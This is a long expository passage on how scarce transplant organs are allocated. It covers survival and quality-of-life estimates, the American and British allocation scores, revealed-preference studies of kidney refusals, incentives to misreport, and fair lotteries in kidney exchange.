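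In the last row, more of the transplanted patients were alive after five years, but they had lived for less time on average, because a transplant raises the risk of death at first and lowers it later. In the first months, patients with the best-studied standard kidneys died at about twice the rate of those who stayed on dialysis, and patients with the kidneys in the last row died at about three times the rate. Someone who dies in the second month loses nearly all of the five years, and a few extra survivors at the end don't make up for that lost time.

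Older patients mostly get the kidneys that help them least. Of the 1,580 recipients aged 75 or over, 80% received a kidney from an expanded-criteria donor after brain death, 11.6% received the type in the last row, and only 5.5% received one from a standard-criteria donor after brain death.

*The ERA Registry Annual Report 2023*, from the European Renal Association, gives five-year survival for people aged 75 and over as 25% on dialysis and 58% after a first transplant, a raw gap of 33 points. In the emulated trials, the gap was 13 to 17 points for three kinds of kidney and 4 points for the fourth. The populations and years differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the raw gap seems to come from doctors putting only their fitter patients on the waiting list.

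Selection bias remains even when the comparison is limited to patients on the waiting list. The registries recorded other illnesses only when patients joined the list, and had no data on frailty or on periods when a patient was temporarily too ill for surgery. Doctors presumably accept kidneys more readily for patients who are doing well, so Bourquin thinks the remaining bias overstates the benefit. Stopping at five years understates it, because a kidney that works for ten years is counted for only five.

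For livers, selection tends to go in the opposite direction. If the sickest patients get transplants first, the records rarely show how soon they would have died without one. A statistician who simply drops them from the waiting-list data on the day of the operation is left with healthier patients, and will overestimate how long the very sick would live without a transplant.

Even a perfect study would estimate only the average benefit across a group of patients. In *Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate*, which covers patients aged 60 and over, five-year survival was 82% after a transplant and 80% on the waiting list. After correcting for immortal time bias, the study found no significant benefit overall, but the effect differed substantially between patients with and without cardiovascular disease. Hellemans and colleagues found a benefit from standard kidneys even among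 patients with heart disease or diabetes, so it isn't settled which older patients gain. An average gain of two years could mean that every patient gains two years, or that half gain six and the other half lose two. In the second case, an allocator would want to treat the two halves very differently.

### Putting a number on quality of life

Two methods of finding quality scores ask people to make hypothetical choices.

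In the *standard gamble*, a patient chooses between ten more years on dialysis for certain and a treatment that gives ten years of full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them immediately. The interviewer changes *p* until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 80%, dialysis scores 0.8, because full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

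In the *time trade-off*, the patient chooses between two certain outcomes, ten years on dialysis or a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the patient finds the two equally good. If that happens at 6.4 healthy years, dialysis scores 6.4/10, or 0.64.

The same patient can consistently give both answers. Suppose the patient cares more about the next few years than about later ones, and values *t* healthy years at √*t* and *t* years on dialysis at 0.8 × √*t*. The gamble compares ten years on dialysis with a chance of ten healthy years, so √10 cancels and the answer is 80%. In the trade-off, *x* healthy years are worth as much as ten years on dialysis when √*x* = 0.8 × √10, so *x* is 0.64 × 10, or 6.4 years. The methods would agree if the patient valued every year equally. Multiplying years by a score assumes this, so neither 0.8 nor 0.64 makes the QALY formula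 correct for this patient.

Scores also differ because many people refuse all but a tiny risk of immediate death, which raises gamble scores, and some refuse on principle to give up any time at all. People who live with a condition usually score it higher than healthy people who try to imagine it, so a committee has to decide whose answers to use.

For older kidney patients, the quality score can matter more than the survival forecast. If survival on dialysis falls steadily to 53% over five years, the 75-year-old whose kidney adds 1.8 months can expect to live about 46 of the 60 months without the kidney and 48 with it. If dialysis scores 0.7 and life with a transplant 0.8, the gain is about 6 quality-adjusted months, most of it from feeling better. With the same scores, the kidneys in the last row of the table give a gain of about 3.5 quality-adjusted months, despite a loss of 1.4 months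 of life. If 0.7 and 0.8 were gamble answers from someone like the patient above, that person's trade-off answers would be 0.49 and 0.64, and using those would raise the 75-year-old's gain from about 6 months to about 8.

### What the American scores predict

*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 127 articles on the scores that rank American patients. Most of the accuracy figures it collects are *c-statistics*. A c-statistic is the probability that, of two patients who die at different times, the score gave the higher risk to the one who died first, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because it measures only the order, a score can have a high c-statistic and still get every patient's survival time wrong.

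**MELD**, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, ranks liver patients by their risk of dying soon without a transplant. The current version, MELD 3.0, uses blood tests for bilirubin (which a failing liver doesn't clear), clotting, sodium, albumin and creatinine (which failing kidneys don't clear), plus the patient's sex. When sodium and albumin are normal, the formula reduces to

6 + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(clotting ratio) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.33 if female

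A man with a bilirubin of 4, a clotting ratio of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 20.5. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman who is just as ill might have a creatinine of 1.2. The last term adds 1.33 points to her score, raising it from 18.0 to 19.4, which makes up about half of the difference in this example.

MELD 3.0 predicts death within 90 days with a c-statistic of 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the previous version. This is the best figure in the review, but the prediction is also the easiest, because it does not cover survival after a transplant. The score works poorly for people with liver cancer, whose liver may still function well while the tumour grows. OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* explains that hospitals can ask a national board for a higher "exception score" when a patient's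 need is more urgent than the calculated score reflects.

Transplant services consider transparency as well as accuracy when they choose a formula. In 2018 Bertsimas and colleagues published a machine-learning alternative to MELD that, in simulations, reduced deaths in every group of patients. The American network still adopted MELD 3.0, partly because other researchers could check it and people could understand it.

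**KDPI**, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, ranks kidneys by their estimated risk of failure, based on the donor's age, size, medical history, kidney function and cause of death. It is a percentile, so a KDPI of 20 means that about 80% of donors' kidneys are expected to do worse. The original risk estimate had a c-statistic of only 0.640, meaning it put about 64 pairs of kidneys in 100 in the right order. It also raised the predicted risk for kidneys from Black donors by about 20%, which led hospitals to discard more of them. Removing race lowered the c-statistic to 0.639.

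Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) scores a recipient on age, diabetes, any earlier organ transplant, and years on dialysis. A higher raw score means a shorter expected life. A 30-year-old without diabetes who has spent two years on dialysis scores 0.58, and a 60-year-old with diabetes and the same time on dialysis scores 2.62. Two 60-year-olds who match on all four factors get the same score, even if one of them has serious heart disease. EPTS also doesn't forecast survival on dialysis, so no one can calculate a patient's benefit from it.

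The Lung Allocation Score was closer to a measure of benefit. From 2005 it combined two forecasts, the days a patient would live in the next year without a transplant and the days they would live in the first year after one. The raw score was the second number minus twice the first, which equals the days gained from a transplant minus the days expected without one. Adding 730 and dividing by 10.95 put it on a scale from 0 to 100. (Dale and colleagues mistakenly print a multiplication sign instead of the plus sign.) A patient expected to live 100 days without new lungs and 300 with them scored 76, while one expected to live 250 and 350 scored 53, though they would gain 200 and 100 days respectively.

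The forecast of survival without a transplant had a c-statistic of 0.85, while the forecast of survival after a transplant had one of 0.58. The post-transplant forecast was too low by 10 days for low-risk recipients and by 70 days for high-risk ones, and it used no information about the donor. A 70-day error in it changed the score by 6 points. The same error in the forecast of survival without a transplant changed the score by 13 points because that forecast had double weight, and it was also less accurate for the sickest patients. In March 2023, a new score that used five-year forecasts replaced this one.

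These scores rank the two patients in the original example differently. A score like MELD, which is based only on survival without the organ, ranks the sick patient first, because he would live 1 year without it and the healthy patient would live 3. A score like EPTS, which is based only on survival with the organ, ranks the healthy patient first, because he would live 5 years with it and the sick patient would live 2. The lung formula ties them, because both would survive the first year with or without a transplant. If it counted all years instead of only the first, it would give the sick patient 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 and the healthy patient 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, ranking the sick patient first.

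Dale and colleagues object to this inconsistency, and think it arises partly because designers use one score for both prediction and fairness. Their example is MELD 3.0, which gives women extra points. The review found no study of whether the old score predicted deaths less accurately for women, so it is unclear whether the points correct an inaccurate prediction or compensate for unequal access. Dale and colleagues would keep the prediction as accurate as possible and address fairness in a separate part of the ranking.

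### The British liver score

Britain has gone furthest in allocating an organ by estimated benefit. In March 2018 its transplant service introduced a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the aim was to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Before that, livers went to hospitals by region.

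The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as the patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus their estimated survival on the list. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Survival in this score means expected time alive within the five years, which is the area under a survival curve. If a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100% to 20% over five years without a transplant, their expected time alive is 3 years. If the chance falls steadily to only 60% with a transplant, their expected time alive is 4 years, and the score is 1 year.

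This is the utilitarian rule with a time limit, and the limit changes whom it favours. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a liver transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 9 with one. The younger patient would gain 26 years and the older one 8, but if only the first five years count, the younger gains 1 and the older 4. When almost everyone is likely to survive five years after the operation, the score is roughly five years minus the time the patient would live without a transplant, so the ranking is close to sickest-first.

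Antony Attia and colleagues found this kind of effect when they modelled the scheme in 2024. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient groups, quotes their conclusion that the algorithm predicts more benefit as patients get older. Some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the list would have outranked many younger ones with severe disease. The patient groups say that the five-year limit underestimates younger people's benefit, and that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Younger patients also waited longer before 2018, so the score can't be the whole explanation.

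By November 2019 the committee monitoring the scheme was also worried about how few livers the scheme was offering to patients with liver cancer. A likely cause is the selection described above. Before the scheme, cancer patients often had livers that still worked, and doctors tried to operate before the tumour spread, so few of them would have died on the list. A model fitted to those records would forecast a long life without a transplant and therefore a small benefit. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that patients and doctors need to be able to understand the basis of such decisions.

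Patient groups also complain that the score ignores quality of life. One patient waited over three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. Such a patient scores zero if they would survive all five years with or without a transplant. But if their quality of life were 0.4 on the waiting list and 0.8 after a transplant, they would gain 2 QALYs over those five years. The scheme partly allows for this by giving 10% of the livers, chosen at random, to a separate group of patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching.

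The service's main defence is that the scheme gets livers to those who would benefit most, and the patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting. The figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too sick for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and one year of follow-up is too short to show most of the life-years the scheme was meant to add.

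The service also updated the score's statistical estimates in October 2022, nearly three years after the committee raised the cancer problem. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

A formal review followed, and the British Liver Trust expected its report by summer 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. Rowe appears to have co-written the letter about implausible output. PSC Support welcomed the review in its *NLOS* response and agreed that the scheme had to change. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were then to work out how the review's recommendations would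 affect the ranking. Meanwhile, the policy in force from October 2025 still allocated livers through the scheme.

### How an error reaches the allocation

We know the size of the error from the five-year limit, so we can calculate how it affects the result under each rule. The table shows this for the two liver patients above, counting total years of life and allowing a lottery.

| Rule | 30-year-old's chance, full forecasts (4→30 against 1→9) | Same, five-year limit (4→5 against 1→5) |
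|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional | 49% | 0% |
| Normalised max-min | 49% | 20% |
| Max-min | 15% | 20% |

The limit reverses the utilitarian choice and removes the younger patient's chance under proportional fairness. The max-min allocation hardly changes, because it depends mostly on who has least, and the limit doesn't affect the short forecasts.

Random errors behave differently. Suppose that, for the original two patients, the only error is in the estimate of how long the sick patient would live without the organ. The true figure is 1 year.

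| Rule | Sick patient's chance if doctors forecast 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Normalised max-min | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| Max-min | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here a six-month error in either direction determines which patient proportional fairness chooses, but it doesn't change the utilitarian or max-min choice. This is because the error changes both the sick patient's gain and the baseline against which proportional fairness measures it. The other two rules can also be sensitive to errors like this, but not for this pair of patients.

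Ranking a long list of patients by forecast also tends to select those whose forecasts are wrong. If 20 patients would each gain exactly 5 years, and each forecast is equally likely to be a year too high or a year too low, the patient at the top will almost certainly have a forecast of 6. A utilitarian allocator who looked only at forecasts would repeatedly expect more benefit than patients got. A max-min allocator would instead give priority to people whose remaining time the doctors had underestimated.

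If utility means years gained and there is only one organ, proportional fairness requires knowing only who would benefit. Even that can be hard to know. In the kidney study, the death rate for a 75-year-old who received a kidney from the last row of the table could plausibly be 30% lower than on dialysis or 33% higher. Suppose the other candidate would gain 2.7 months. If doctors think the 75-year-old would gain a tenth of a month, proportional fairness gives that patient a 50% chance of getting the kidney, and max-min fairness, which tries to equalise the gains, gives 96%. If they think the patient would lose a tenth of a month, the chance is zero under both rules. The two forecasts differ by six days, far less than the study could detect.

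## Inferring utilities from patients' and doctors' choices

A survival forecast built from registry records leaves out things a patient and their surgeon may know, such as how frail the patient has become since joining the list. They use that knowledge whenever they accept or refuse an organ. Economists call the method of inferring what people value from what they choose *revealed preference*. The American kidney list suits the method because patients can refuse an offer without losing their place.

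### What an observer can learn from a refusal

Suppose a dialysis patient is offered a kidney that would add 6 years to her life. If she waits, she expects a kidney worth 10 years to come up, but she may die or become too sick for surgery first. If she has a 75% chance of lasting that long, waiting is worth 7.5 years and she should refuse. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth 5 years and she should accept.

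From a refusal alone, we can infer that the patient valued waiting more than accepting that kidney, but not how much more. Many such decisions, by patients with different prospects about kidneys of different quality, narrow down the values patients place on each option.

*Operations Research to Solve Kidney Allocation Problems* (Sekercioglu and Fu, 2023) describes a model by Ahn and Hornberger that uses a patient's QALYs and attitude to risk to calculate the lowest-quality kidney the patient should accept. Revealed preference works in the opposite direction, inferring patients' utilities from the kidneys they accepted.

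### From acceptance rates to values

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Allocations Under Alternative Waitlist Designs*, estimated patients' values from records of the New York City area. In their model a kidney's value to a patient has two parts. One depends on features in the records, such as the donor's age and the tissue match. The other stands for everything the records miss, and the model treats it as a random draw from a bell curve for each offer. The patient accepts if the two together exceed the value of waiting. The estimation goes roughly like this:

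1. Fit a formula for the probability that a patient of a given kind accepts a kidney of a given kind.
2. Estimate how fast patients die or leave the list.
3. Use the list's priority rules to work out which offers a patient who keeps waiting can expect.
4. Combine these to get the value of waiting.
5. Work out how much each kidney must be worth, compared with waiting, to produce the acceptance rate in step 1.

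A simplified case shows how steps 4 and 5 work. Suppose a patient receives 10 similar offers a year and accepts each with probability 10%. She then accepts only when the random part of the value is at least 1.28 standard deviations above average, because 10% of the area under a bell curve lies above that point. So a typical kidney is worth 1.28 units less to her than waiting, where one unit is a standard deviation of the random part.

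Averaged over all offers, with refusals counted as zero, an offer gives her 0.047 units more than waiting would. Suppose patients leave the list without a kidney at a rate of 10% a year, and she discounts future benefits by a further 5% a year. The value of waiting is then

10 × 0.047 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 3.2 units

and a typical kidney is worth 3.2 − 1.3, or about 1.9.

For a patient who also accepts one offer in ten but receives only 5 offers a year, the same arithmetic gives 1.6 for waiting and 0.3 for a typical kidney. The two patients refuse equally often, but the method assigns them very different values because the patient with more offers has more to gain by waiting and still accepts as often. The result therefore depends on patients predicting their future offers fairly accurately. A patient who wrongly expects a perfect kidney next month will refuse a good one, and the method will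 assign that kidney a low value.

### Comparing rules for the list

Once researchers have the values, they can use them to predict what would happen under a different rule. They can't reuse the old acceptance rates, because a patient whom the new rule moves up the list has more reason to be choosy, and each refusal passes a kidney on to somebody else. They have to find a set of choices in which everyone's decisions make sense given everyone else's. The simulation software that American planners used for kidney reforms assumed that patients would keep accepting the same offers whatever the rule.

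Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues found that some kidneys appeal to every patient, but patients also differ a good deal in which kidneys suit them. Past reforms of the list mostly moved benefit from some patients to others, while total welfare and the number of discarded kidneys stayed close to what a simple first-come, first-served list would have produced. The standard rules from queueing theory also fell far short of the best possible. A rule they designed raised patients' welfare by as much as an 18.2% increase in the supply of donors would. If that held nationally, it would be like adding about 3,800 kidneys to the 21,052 from deceased donors transplanted in 2025.

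### The unit of a revealed utility

The 18.2% is in an unusual unit because we can't infer the absolute size of a patient's values from choices alone. If we multiplied all of one patient's values by four, including the random part and the value of waiting, the patient would accept and refuse exactly the same kidneys. The values of 1.9 and 0.3 in the example therefore don't show that the patient with more offers would benefit more. If one unit represents one year of life for her and ten years for the other patient, a typical kidney adds 1.9 years for her and 3 for the other.

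Measuring welfare by donor supply is a way round this problem. For each patient, we find the percentage increase in donors that would have been as good as the new rule. The patient's own scale cancels out, so each answer is meaningful for that patient. But to get one figure for the whole list, we have to combine the answers. Suppose a reform is worth 20% more donors to one patient and 10% fewer to another. Averaging these gives a gain of 5%, which assumes that 1% more donors counts the same for both patients. It may not, since a patient who has poor prospects with any kidney might care little about a 20% increase in donors.

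Proportional fairness and normalised max-min fairness don't need a common unit, so they can use revealed values if utility means the gain over life without a transplant. The other two rules do need a common unit, which the allocator must get from another source. Revealed values also can't be used to measure utility relative to immediate death, the other baseline in this debate, because nobody on the kidney list chooses between a kidney and dying today.

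### Whether choices follow survival

Years of life can be compared across patients, so one can check whether patients' choices lead to more of them. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, did this for 175,640 Americans who joined the kidney waiting list between 2000 and 2010, and followed them until February 2020. They measured the benefit of a transplant as the patient's median survival with the kidney minus median survival without it.

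Simply comparing patients who accepted kidneys with patients who refused them would be misleading, since the two groups may differ in health. The researchers instead relied on two sources of variation that should be unrelated to a patient's health. One was luck in which offers a patient received. Two similar patients can join the same list at different times, and within two years one may reach the top of the ranking for several good donors while the other reaches it for none. Comparing such patients gives the effect of a transplant, but only for people whose transplant depended on that luck.

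To predict what would happen to other patients, the researchers also used changes in local scarcity. Patients are choosier when donors have recently been plentiful. Doubling the number of recent donors lowered the chance that a patient accepted an offer by about three percentage points. By comparing who accepted offers as scarcity changed, they could estimate how choosy different patients are and whether choosy patients fare differently.

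The table compares the actual transplants with three hypothetical allocations, for patients who joined in 2005.

| Allocation | Average years gained per transplant | Recipients' expected years without a transplant | Recipients aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.54 | 6.95 | 29% |
| Priority order, no refusals allowed | 8.05 | 6.97 | 29% |
| Actual | 9.29 | 7.11 | 27% |
| Largest total gain | 14.08 | 7.61 | 17% |

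The right to refuse accounts for most of the actual list's 1.75-year advantage over a random draw. Patients were about 12 percentage points more likely to accept a perfect tissue match, which added more than two years to survival. They chose less well on donor age. They were 9 points more likely to accept kidneys from donors aged 18 to 35 than from donors in early middle age, though the survival difference was about four months and not statistically significant.

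Patients who were choosier for reasons the records don't show tended to live longer without a transplant and to gain less from one. Their refusals therefore sent kidneys to people who needed them more. The doctors' unrecorded sense that a particular kidney suited a particular patient had no measurable link to survival. (In education, the paper notes, earlier work found that parents' choice of school doesn't track how much the school improves results once one allows for the other pupils. Kidney patients have experienced surgeons to advise them.)

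Most of the remaining potential gain in life-years comes from choosing who gets a transplant. Differences between patients account for a standard deviation of 3.26 years in the benefit of a transplant, compared with 0.99 for differences between donors and 0.41 for how well patient and donor fit. Rearranging kidneys among the same recipients would add only about 0.6 years to the average. This limits how much revealed preference can help an allocator, because a patient's choices show which kidney is better for that patient, while the large gains come from comparing patients with each other.

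Maximizing the total years of life gained would favor younger and healthier recipients over the sickest, because patients who would live longer without a transplant usually gain more from one. Giving kidneys to the patients with the shortest expected survival would add an average of only 3.41 years, 76% below the maximum. A planner who could see only patients' recorded characteristics could reach 11.04 years, 1.75 more than the actual list, but would have to tell patients which kidney to take, or that they would get none.

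### Why first come, first served encourages refusals

In the fluid model of the waiting list, the order of service within a class did not affect average outcomes, because patients accepted every kidney they were offered. The order matters once patients can refuse. Suppose a good kidney worth 10 years arrives every January and a marginal one worth 4 years every July, and each patient has a 90% chance of surviving any six months. The allocator offers kidneys in order of arrival on the list.

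In July the patient at the front can refuse the marginal kidney and take the good one in January, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 years. The second patient must wait for the January after that, three half-years away, which is worth 7.3 years. For the third and fourth patients, waiting is worth 5.9 and 4.8 years. All four refuse, and the fifth, for whom waiting is worth 3.9 years, would be the first to accept. Deaths further up the line would make waiting worth even more. A kidney deteriorates while surgeons look for a taker, so this one may be unusable by the time anyone accepts it.

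Each refusal is sensible for the patient who makes it, but refusals don't add any good kidneys to the supply. Someone on the list would have received each January kidney anyway, so a discarded July kidney is a pure loss of 4 years. When a patient who refused later takes a good kidney, the loss falls on the next person, who could have had it.

Su and Zenios (2004), in *Patient Choice in Kidney Allocation: The Role of the Queueing Discipline*, analysed this in a model with identical patients who may die while waiting. In the model, first come, first served makes patients more inclined to refuse marginal organs, which leads to waste, and last come, first served is the remedy. If somebody new joins every few months, the newest patient in July knows that someone newer will get the January kidney, so she accepts the marginal one. In an example fitted to American data, controlling patients' choices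 better brought as much benefit as a 25% increase in organs.

A transplant service would find it hard to tell its longest-waiting patients that they now come last, and the rule would reward anyone who left the list and rejoined. The assumption of identical patients also matters, because a rule that gets everyone to take the first kidney offered loses the benefit of matching different patients to different kidneys. A later paper, *Patient Choice in Kidney Allocation: A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Model* (Su and Zenios, 2005), lets both patients and kidneys vary. The allocator maximizes total benefit, subject to the condition that patients accept only offers at least as good as what they expect from waiting.

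### Letting patients choose a queue

That condition assumes the allocator knows each patient's type. *Recipient Choice Can Address the Efficiency-Equity Trade-off in Kidney Transplantation* drops this assumption. In its model, only patients know how well they would do after a transplant. The allocator sets up several queues, each with its own kind of kidney and expected wait, and patients join the one they prefer.

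Take a low-risk patient who would gain 20 years from a good kidney and 10 from a marginal one, and a high-risk patient who would gain 9 and 8. Suppose a year of waiting costs either of them 1.5 years of benefit. If the allocator simply asked who was low-risk and gave those people the good kidneys, both patients would say they were. Suppose instead that the queue for marginal kidneys takes a year and the queue for good ones takes four:

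| | Marginal kidney after 1 year | Good kidney after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patient | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| High-risk patient | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | 9 − 6 = 3 |

Each patient now picks the queue meant for them, which reveals whether they are high-risk or low-risk. The loss from the extra wait has to be more than the 1 year that the high-risk patient would gain from the better kidney, and less than the 10 years that the low-risk patient would gain. Any difference in waiting time between about eight months and six and a half years would work.

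To get patients to reveal their risk, an allocator must leave one group an extra benefit, which economists call an *information rent*, so that its members don't pose as another group. Under an efficiency objective, the good kidneys go to low-risk patients, so high-risk patients have a reason to pose as low-risk, and the rent goes to them. Su and Zenios also consider maximising the lowest utility, as a max-min allocator would. This favours high-risk patients, so low-risk patients have a reason to pose as high-risk, and the rent goes to them instead. Letting patients choose freely among queues led to results between those of the two objectives.

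The scheme relies on patients knowing their own prospects and on everyone disliking waiting in a predictable way. A high-risk patient who feels well on dialysis might join the long queue and die while waiting.

### Whose choice it is

Sekercioglu and Fu point out that in most allocation systems the transplant team has the final say over when to operate. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini do not separate the surgeon's decision from the patient's, and they warn that surgeons' interests may differ from their patients' survival. A hospital that regulators judge by how many recipients are alive after a year has a reason to refuse a risky kidney, even if the transplant would add several years to the patient's life on average. The method would then treat the hospital's caution as evidence that the patient places a low value on the kidney.

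The scale of American refusals also suggests that many have little to do with individual patients. The 38 million refused offers that Ashlagi and Roth cite average about 43 patients per decision. A hospital is probably judging the kidney when it turns it down for all its patients at once, and is more likely to be judging the patient when it refuses for one and accepts for the next. Counting all 38 million refusals as separate choices would therefore greatly overstate how much information they provide.

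Researchers can also ask patients directly. In *Patient Preferences for Waiting Time and Kidney Quality* (2022), an experiment from Northwestern University, patients weigh a lower-quality kidney today against a better one later. Surgeons don't influence answers to hypothetical questions, but people may choose differently when offered a real kidney.

### When people can gain by misreporting

Allocation rules also rely on what hospitals report, and some hospitals have apparently taken advantage of this. Before 2002, American liver patients in intensive care ranked above those outside it. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals paid to settle federal claims that they had exaggerated how ill some liver patients were, or put them in intensive care unnecessarily, to get them organs sooner. The University of Illinois paid the most, $2 million. The MELD score, introduced in 2002, is based on blood tests,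 which are harder to exaggerate than a ward assignment.

Patients could also manipulate inferred utilities if an allocator used them. For example, if the allocator sent the best kidneys to patients whose past refusals suggested that they cared most about quality, patients would have a reason to refuse kidneys they would otherwise accept.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever other people report. A lottery that uses no reports from patients is strategy-proof, but max-min and proportional fairness are in general not strategy-proof when people report their own utilities.

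Under max-min fairness, a patient can gain by misreporting how long he would live. In the original example, the sick patient lives 1 year without the organ and 2 with it, and the healthy patient lives 3 years without it and 5 with it. The healthy patient has no chance of getting the organ. If he claims that he would live only 6 months without it and 2 years with it, the allocator equalises the two patients' expected years of life, 1 + *p* and 2 − 1.5*p*, where *p* is the sick patient's chance. This gives *p* = 0.4, so the healthy patient now has a 60% chance.

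Under proportional fairness, his chance is 25% if he reports truthfully. He gains nothing by multiplying all his figures by ten, because the rule ignores their scale. But he can raise his chance to 67% by understating his baseline, saying he would live 2 years without the organ instead of 3.

Measuring utility as years gained removes the baseline, and with a single organ it also removes any reason to lie, because everyone who would benefit gets the same chance. With two different organs, patients can again gain by lying. In the earlier example, a young patient would gain 10 years from a good kidney or 4 from a marginal one, and an old patient 5 or 4. Proportional fairness gives the good kidney to the young patient. If the old patient claims that the marginal kidney would add only 1 year, the allocator maximises (4 + 6*q*)(5 − 4*q*), where *q* is the young patient's chance of the good kidney,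 and gets *q* = 0.29. The old patient's true expected gain rises from 4 years to 4.7, and the young patient's falls from 10 to 5.75. Under max-min fairness, the young patient can raise their chance of the good kidney from 14% to 40% by claiming that the marginal one would add 1 year instead of 4.

A long waiting list reduces the incentive to misreport if utility means years gained. Proportional fairness then works like a market in which patients spend equal numbers of tokens, and one patient among thousands hardly affects the prices. If utility counts all the years a patient has left, patients benefit from understating their baseline survival however long the list is, because doing so raises their own weight.

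In 2013, Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed a method that removes the incentive to misreport utilities. The allocator finds the proportionally fair allocation, then gives each person only a fraction of their share. The fraction is the product of everyone else's utilities in that allocation, divided by what that product would have been if the person had not taken part. A person's final utility is therefore the product of all the utilities, divided by a number that their own report can't change. An honest report leads the allocator to maximise that product, so lying can't help. Everyone gets at least about 37% of the utility that proportional fairness would have given them.

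In the kidney example, the old patient would gain 5 years if the young patient weren't there, but gains 4 when both are, so the young patient gets the good kidney only four times in five. The old patient no longer benefits from lying, because it would cut their expected gain from 4 years to 2.7. But one time in five, the allocator has to leave a good kidney unused.

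## Allocating with rankings, compatibility or lotteries alone

Asking people for their utilities gives them reasons to lie, and removing those reasons can leave good organs unused. An allocator can avoid this problem by using other information instead of utilities, such as which kidneys a patient's body would accept, how patients rank the kidneys, or only who would benefit at all.

### Swapping donors

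Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. If two such donors are each compatible with the other's patient, they can swap recipients. Surgeons perform all four operations at once, because a donor could otherwise back out after their own patient had received a kidney.

*Pairwise kidney exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) treats each patient-donor pair as a point in a network and links two pairs if they can swap donors. Blood and tissue tests can establish the links. A patient's utility is the probability of getting a compatible kidney.

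Using that probability as utility requires patients and surgeons to be indifferent among all compatible kidneys from healthy living donors. The American surgeons who worked with Roth and his co-authors were more or less indifferent, since such kidneys lasted about equally long however close the tissue match. Roth and colleagues mention a "European" view that a closer match helps. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini found that it does, at least for kidneys from deceased donors. Yılmaz (2011) relaxes the assumption for programmes that combine living and deceased donors, by allowing living donors' kidneys to do better than deceased donors' kidneys.

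Suppose six patients each have an incompatible donor, and the possible swaps are these:

- Patient 1 can swap with patient 2, 3 or 4.
- Patients 2 and 3 can swap only with patient 1.
- Patients 4, 5 and 6 can all swap with one another.

At most four of the six can get a kidney. An allocator who always pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 reaches that number, but patients 3 and 6 never have a chance. The *egalitarian lottery* finds the patients whose best possible average chance is lowest, gives them equal chances, and then does the same for whoever is left:

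1. Patients 2 and 3 both depend on patient 1, who can swap with only one of them, so each gets a 50% chance.
2. Patient 1 now has no swaps to spare. Patients 4, 5 and 6 have only one another, and one swap treats two of the three, so each gets a 67% chance.
3. Patient 1 gets a kidney for certain.

A coin toss and a three-way draw are enough to carry this out. Patient 1 never swaps with patient 4, because that would lower the chances of patients 2 and 3, which are the lowest.

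Roth and his co-authors prove that this lottery is *Lorenz-dominant*, meaning that for every number k, the combined chances of the k worst-off patients are at least as large as under any other lottery. Max-min and proportional fairness therefore choose the same chances, which also maximize the number of transplants. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Egalitarian Pairwise Kidney Exchange*, give fast algorithms for finding these chances in large networks.

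Fairness does not reduce the number of transplants here, because every Pareto efficient set of swaps treats the same number of patients. If one set treats more patients than another, some path in the network alternates between swaps from the two sets and begins and ends with a swap from the larger set. Suppose the allocator replaces the smaller set's swaps along that path with the larger set's. Everyone who had a kidney still gets one, and the two patients at the ends of the path now get one too, so the smaller set was not Pareto efficient.

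Patients may still gain very different numbers of years from a transplant. These differences don't affect the proportionally fair lottery, because the gains cancel out of the product as they did with a single organ. But max-min fairness in years gained would shift chances towards the patients who gain least.

A hospital that doesn't want to use a lottery can rank the patients instead. It goes down the ranking and keeps each patient if some set of swaps can treat that patient and everyone already kept. If the six patients are ranked in numerical order, patients 1, 2, 4 and 5 get kidneys. Keeping a high-priority patient never displaces more than one other person.

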